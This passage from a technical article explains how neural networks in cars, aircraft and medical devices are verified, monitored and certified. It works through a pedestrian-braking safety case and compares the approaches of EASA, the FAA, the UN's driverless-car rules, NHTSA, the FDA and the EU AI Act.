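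Engineers can prove that this rule works for a stationary obstacle without knowing anything about the network, because the proof assumes the network does the worst thing it can between checks. Such a proof can cover every speed and distance in the range. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes nine similar control tasks, each with two to six measured quantities. Verifiers try to prove over the whole range that a system starting in a safe region stays there.

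The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the monitor needs a distance measurement that does not come from the network it is guarding, and a radar may miss a pedestrian or react to a harmless metal object. Second, a safe action must be available. A car can usually brake, although a sudden stop on a freeway is dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop in the air.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some assumptions, such as a limit on speed, are easy to monitor. It is much harder to detect that an image is unlike those used in testing. There is no correct answer to check against at the time, just as when a hospital monitors a network on new patients, so monitors have to rely on indirect signs.

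An activation pattern is one such sign. A monitor could reject any image that lacks the usual pattern for the digit it shows. The following rates are calculated from counts that Geng and colleagues published for 10,000 test images. A ReLU belongs to a digit's pattern if it is active in at least the stated share of that digit's training images, or inactive in at least that share. Lowering the share adds ReLUs to the pattern and makes it stricter.

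| Agreement required among training images | Test images that do not fit their own digit's pattern | Matches with a wrong digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 208 |
| 99% | 22% | 24 |
| 95% | 71% | 1 |
| 90% | 92% | 0 |

The strictest pattern allows no wrong matches but would reject almost every ordinary image. These images also came from the same source as the training data, so the counts do not measure how well the method detects unfamiliar images.

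Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose one flags 95% of unfamiliar images and only 1% of familiar ones, and 1 image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Of the 36,000 images in an hour, it would correctly flag about 34 and wrongly flag about 360, or one every ten seconds. A car cannot brake hard that often. It could wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but it would travel another 7.5 metres in half a second. Slowing down is more practical. At 36 kilometres an hour, the stopping distance falls from 23.25 metres to about 11.

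### An emergency-braking function, claim by claim

Suppose a developer wants approval for a function that brakes for pedestrians in daylight, on dry city streets, at up to 54 kilometres an hour. A camera network detects the pedestrians, simple braking logic decides when to stop, and a radar provides a separate distance measurement. The developer could support the claims as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go wrong |
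|---|---|---|
| The network detects pedestrians early enough | Tests on new encounters in several cities | Rare appearances, unfamiliar places |
| A small change in brightness does not make it lose a detected pedestrian | Proofs around the test images | Images unlike those tested |
| The logic brakes fully whenever the reported distance is too short | Proof for every speed and distance in the range | A wrong distance report |
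| The car's computer calculates what the engineers verified | Limits on rounding errors, tests on the actual chip | Later software or hardware changes |
| The brakes achieve the assumed deceleration | Track tests, measured failure rates of parts | Wear, oil on the road |
| The car is within its permitted conditions | Monitors for speed, rain, light and unfamiliar images | Missed warnings |

Tests also check the specification. If the car brakes too late on a test track even though the logic did what the engineers proved it would, the mistake is in the rule or its assumptions.

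Suppose a car meets a pedestrian emergency once in 1,000 hours, and the network detects the pedestrian in time in all of 2,995 independent test encounters. With 95% confidence, the network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, so a miss happens less than once in a million hours. If the radar prevents a collision in 90% of the emergencies that the network misses, the remaining collisions happen less than once in 10 million hours. That upper bound, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is still a hundred times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

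The radar's 90% detection rate has to hold for the pedestrians the camera misses, who may also be harder for the radar to detect. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need 29 such cases, with the radar detecting the pedestrian in every one. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, collecting those cases would take about 29,000 encounters. Further proofs about the braking logic would not change either rate, because both depend on how well the sensors and the network detect real people.

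## What regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices now accept

The developer of a neural network that brakes for pedestrians would face different rules in each market. In Europe, an authority would have to approve the car before anyone could buy it. In the United States, the developer would declare the car compliant, and the regulator could seek a recall afterwards. Neither the European nor the American aviation authority is yet ready to let a similar camera network control any airliner function as critical as pedestrian braking. None of these regulators bans neural networks or requires anyone to be able to interpret the weights, but they differ in the evidence they accept instead and in how serious a failure they will risk based on that evidence.

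### Two scales for a network in an aircraft

Aviation engineers give each piece of software a design assurance level (DAL) based on the worst failure it could cause. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety. Developers have to meet more of DO-178C's objectives at higher levels.

EASA, the European regulator, adds a scale for how much the AI does on its own. EASA (2026) describes four levels, shown here with an invented example of each:

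| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts engine readings for an archive |
| 1 | Helps a person analyse or decide | Suggests a cruising altitude |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Taxies the aircraft while a pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flies a cargo drone that nobody is watching |

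A system at a low level on this scale can still cause harm, because a tired pilot may follow a bad suggestion. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human's role must be realistic in abnormal conditions too. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms show why that warning is needed.

EASA does not currently accept learned components at level A or B, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace. It also restricts developers to supervised learning, in which a network trains on labelled examples, and requires them to finish training before the network goes into service. Developers can't get around the ban on levels A and B by putting the network inside a larger conventional system, because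 the network must still meet the full requirements of its assigned level.

Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the ceiling to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. The limits of testing are another reason to set it at about this level. A major failure may have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Demonstrating that under the 3/*p* rule takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with a hundred units running day and night. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ per hour would take the same units about 3,400 years.

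### What learning assurance asks for

EASA uses learning assurance as a substitute for readable code. Its definition closely follows that of conventional development assurance, but developers must find and correct errors in the learning process, and must also show that the trained network generalises and is robust.

Suppose a company wants approval for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach and outlines it on the pilot's display. EASA's 2024 guidance includes a similar visual landing system, from the Swiss company Daedalean, as a worked example. The applicant would first state the network's operational design domain, perhaps paved runways in daylight with visibility above five kilometres. It would then have to show that its images cover that domain without important gaps and that the labels are correct. If the domain includes winter but the images contain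 hardly any snow, a good test score would not be enough.

The developer also records how it produced each version of the network, from the raw images through every preparation step and training run to the final weights. This record replaces part of the traceability that conventional code has. An engineer still can't trace a weight to a requirement, but if the network failed on snow, an investigator could find out which images it was trained on and who labelled them.

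The request for generalization is harder to satisfy. EASA wants applicants to give a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs, and the simplest limit from learning theory is useless for a large network. For a layer with 15 million weights and a million training examples, the limit came to 33,300%. Smaller networks have much lower limits. With 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, the same calculation gives an error rate of at most 2.2% if the network gets all million examples right. A hundred million examples would lower the limit to 0.022%. Theory can therefore help with a very small network, especially if a computer can generate the right answers, but the developer of the runway detector would have to rely mainly on independent test images.

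The developer tests the network's robustness to noise, small changes to the input and conditions outside normal operation. The tests must also cover the version that flies, because developers usually train the network on powerful machines and then convert it to run on a small aircraft computer. They have to show that the conversion has not made it worse. If they later change that computer, they have to work out which evidence to redo. This requirement is sensible because differences in rounding can easily invalidate a proof.

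EASA distinguishes between explanations for engineers and assessors, who need enough information to find faults and justify the design, and explanations for pilots, who need enough to judge an output when they use it. An outline around the runway serves pilots fairly well because they can compare it with the view through the windscreen. For engineers, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps, but earlier experiments showed that these can look convincing even when they reveal little about what a network has learned. EASA can still approve a model that nobody can fully explain, but it expects further safety measures to cover the remaining risk, which makes approval more expensive.

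According to EASA's guidance, aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules or facts the system uses.

### Rules and a standard that are still drafts

EASA's guidance is not legally binding, and the agency sets conditions for each project while it prepares the rules. It published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September.

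Meanwhile, the guidance has progressed further than the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released new draft guidance on Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It accepted comments until 12 August.

The industry's own standard is also late. ED-324, which SAE International calls ARP6983, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. The development process that Kaakai and colleagues described in 2022 was a proposal for its core. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported that the first ballot of SAE's members produced about 1,800 comments, and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

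The draft standard applies only to functions that the safety analysis rates level C or lower, and it excludes systems that go on learning in service. Developers follow a W-shaped process, with one V for specifying, training and checking the model and another for building it into the aircraft's hardware and software. SAE International and EUROCAE treat the finished model as ordinary software, which is qualified only if it is correct. This rules out treating wrong classifications as random hardware failures, which Swedish car engineers had asked about. The developer still has to agree in advance on how much error counts as correct.

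EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support the new rules. The FAA thinks it focuses too much on how developers work and too little on the network they produce. The FAA instead wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. If the regulators don't agree, a company might have to prepare two sets of evidence for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues think that cost could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether.

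### A cruise-altitude adviser tests the American route

The FAA has not proposed special rules for AI. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the agency says it expects its existing regulations to be adequate, because they require a system to do its job and fail safely without prescribing how to build it. However, its guidance on showing compliance doesn't fit neural networks. The FAA describes their weights as "often inscrutable to human review" and accepts that nobody can trace them to higher-level requirements. It also notes that engineers may be unable to list the ways a network can misbehave, which a conventional failure analysis requires.

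The FAA works out case by case what evidence is needed, starting with functions where a failure would do little harm. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Every new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance. For now, the FAA leaves systems that learn in flight to researchers.

The best-documented case is a function from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of a calculation that takes much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, its data and its training. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded it in an approved issue paper, the FAA's document for settling unusual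 certification questions. Approval of an issue paper does not certify the equipment.

*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that a Collins engineer told a panel the company "started small" with this function because it aimed to test the certification path. The work with the FAA took more than a year. It shows that a US regulator can agree on evidence for a neural network, but it is a weak precedent for critical functions. This network replaces a known calculation, so engineers can presumably compute the right answer for as many inputs as they like, which nobody can do for a network that interprets camera images.

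A camera-based system has moved more slowly toward approval. Daedalean developed a network that spots other aircraft and birds for the single pilot of a small plane. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. Later that year, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal European approvals of any learned system by the end of December.

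In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a 2026 report on research by GE Aerospace for the agency, studies a network at the highest design assurance level. Its argument is based on three "overarching properties": developers must show that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything else in it does no unacceptable harm. The last is the hardest to show for a network, and the FAA calls it the largest challenge for AI. The report does not authorise anyone to fly such a system.

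The FAA accepts more risk where fewer people are exposed to it. On a small drone, level D may be enough even for a system whose failure could lead to a loss of control. The FAA hopes to learn from drones and experimental aircraft what evidence to ask for in airliners.

### The UN's rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. It passed two closely related texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is for countries, such as EU members, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it is sold. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries that don't require such approval, including the United States.

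The rules rest on four kinds of evidence:

- **A safety management system.** The manufacturer needs audited procedures for handling safety from design until the last car leaves service.
- **A safety case.** The manufacturer has to argue that the car is safe enough, as Waymo does before it releases new software.
- **Several kinds of test.** These combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible.
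- **Monitoring in service.** The manufacturer tracks the cars after release, reports safety problems to the authorities and uses what it learns to correct the safety case.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that each car must record safety data and drive at least as well as a competent human.

The global regulation sets no crash rate, test score or number of miles that a car must achieve. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The draft prescribes no technology, so a manufacturer may use an opaque network if it can make a convincing case that the whole car is safe.

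A single pass mark would be hard to choose. A strict limit on the crash rate would be impossible to demonstrate before release, and RAND's calculation of 275 million miles shows that the limit need not be very strict for this to happen. A fixed set of test scenarios would be practical, but developers could tune a car to pass them, much as a network can learn the peculiarities of one hospital's X-rays. A safety case has the disadvantage of depending on who reads it, since two authorities could read the same argument and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable.

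The "competent human driver" standard is also imprecise, because nobody has measured how often such a driver crashes. Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, so beating it even by a wide margin would not by itself prove that a car meets the UN standard.

Countries can add to the global text. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal and the discussions, China's representative said at a meeting in January 2026 that her country's regulation was based on the draft but had extra and more detailed provisions.

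Three industry standards help manufacturers build a safety case. ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them is broken, such as one whose neural network works as built but fails to detect a woman under an umbrella. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components. According to slides by Critical Systems Labs, a safety-engineering company, it states that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk are "not possible", so developers must construct a safety argument for each project. UL 4600 lists what the safety case for an autonomous product should cover, without setting a pass mark or requiring a particular design.

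### Why American driverless cars came first

American car makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and demand a recall if a car turns out to be unsafe. US law requires those standards to be specific and objective. A rule that a car must stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres is easy to test, but no short test can show that a car will not cause a collision.

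No US federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. A company that uses a neural network to drive a conventional car therefore needs no federal approval of the network, although state rules may apply. Waymo's fleet grew under this arrangement. The company could begin carrying passengers based on its own safety case, and it accumulated its crash record afterwards. Rapid deployment in the United States is thus poor evidence that a regulator examined the network and found it acceptable.

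The public bears the risk while that record builds up. In the school bus case, for example, the regulator dealt with the fault only after it had recurred in cars on public roads.

The United States helped draft the UN regulation and supported it, but the regulation's adoption did not change American law. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, though the safety-case approach could still influence them. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated cars and replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

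### Clearance by comparison with an older device

Regulators have approved far more neural networks for medicine than for aviation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, which passed 1,200 entries in mid-2025. Slightly more than three-quarters of those devices were for radiology. The agency had been adding more than 200 a year, which would bring the total to about 1,500 by late 2026. The list includes various kinds of machine learning, so not every device on it uses a deep network.

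Most of these products reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is substantially equivalent. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A product with no suitable predicate can use a route called De Novo if its risk is low or moderate, and it can then serve as a predicate for later devices. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

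Suppose a company has a network that flags X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that radiologists see them sooner. The company finds an earlier product that does the same, runs its own network on several hundred stored X-rays from a few hospitals, and shows that its sensitivity and specificity are similar to the earlier product's. The regulator's reviewers can judge this evidence without interpreting the network's weights.

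The comparison can also hide a shared weakness. If most of the patients in both companies' tests already had chest drains, two networks that recognise drains would look equally good. The new network would then count as substantially equivalent to the older one, even though both miss untreated patients.

Clinical evidence for AI-enabled medical devices is patchy. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries of 903 devices and found that about 56% reported a clinical performance study, while about a quarter stated that none had been done. Many of the studies used stored data, and only about 2% were randomised trials. The Swedish mammography trial shows what medicine can do, but the FDA normally requires far less.

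### Approving updates before they exist

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for manufacturers who want to retrain a network whenever they have more images. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. For the collapsed-lung network, it might propose to retrain on images from new scanners and promise to release an update only if sensitivity stays above 90% on a separate test set, both overall and for patients without drains. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If the manufacturer wanted the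 network to detect pneumonia as well, it would need a new application.

This is a reasonable compromise between freezing a network and letting its maker change it at will. Its strength depends on the test set, which becomes weaker evidence each time the company reuses it, so a good plan would add new cases or withhold some images from the network's developers.

Aviation has nothing as flexible. An engineer at the air-taxi company Joby told the panel in Evans's report that "the next big question" is how to update a trained model safely without full recertification.

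### The European Union postpones its general rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for makers of "high-risk" AI systems, including on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The 2024 Act includes medical devices in that second group.

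These products are still regulated during the delay. Independent organisations called notified bodies already check most diagnostic software under EU medical-device law. The Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through aviation's own rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the Act's requirements.

### Why the three industries differ

All three industries use networks that people can't read, so opacity alone can't explain why one moves faster than another. Four practical differences explain more:

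| | Airliners | Driverless cars | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of one error | Hundreds of deaths | Usually one or a few deaths | Serious harm to one patient |
| Human backup | Pilots, if they have time to react | Remote staff, too slow for an emergency | Usually a doctor who also sees the image |
| Trials before approval | Simulation and test flights | Simulation, tracks and supervised driving | Often tests on stored images; randomised trials with patients are possible but rare |
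| Speed of feedback | Slow, because accidents are so rare | Fast for minor crashes, slow for deaths | Often slow, because a missed disease may take years to appear |

Medicine's position is the easiest to understand because a doctor can catch some errors, each error affects one patient, and a hospital can compare patients treated with and without the network. However, a network could miss tumours for a long time before anyone at an ordinary hospital noticed. A car collision is obvious within seconds, but the Swedish researchers had to follow women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

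Driverless cars are in use even though nobody in the car can take over and a mistake can kill a stranger. Most of the time they can stop safely, and a large fleet produces data quickly. American law also let them start operating without prior approval.

The standard that networks have to beat is another reason. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at an average of 25 miles an hour. Concorde's regulators allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for catastrophic failures of all the aircraft's systems together, which is more than five times stricter. A driverless car can therefore be clearly safer than human drivers and still be much too dangerous by aviation's standard. An airliner's conventional systems are already so reliable that a network could improve safety only slightly but could reduce it a lot. It makes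 sense to introduce networks in airliners first for advice, or for jobs that conventional software can't do.

### Where proof counts

None of the three regulators requires formal verification of neural networks. Aviation regulators come closest to giving credit for it. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with proofs, and EASA and Collins studied proofs about a neural network in the bearing project. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that formal methods are "being explored" as a way to meet EASA's objectives for neural networks. The FAA says new assurance methods may include criteria for choosing suitable formal methods.

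A car manufacturer could include a formal proof in its safety case, and an assessor could decide how much weight to give it. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software associated with the more serious hazards, but the recommendation was written with conventional code in mind. Proof has almost no role in the regulation of medical devices. FDA reviewers usually see performance on patient data, and nobody could write the specification needed to prove that a tumour detector is correct.

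Under a draft international standard on checking AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119-3, formal methods supplement testing rather than replace it. A proof that the altitude adviser's error stays within 500 feet for every valid input would give the FAA strong evidence for that one claim. The FAA would still want to know who chose 500 feet, whether the list of valid inputs is complete, and how the network behaves on the aircraft's own computer.
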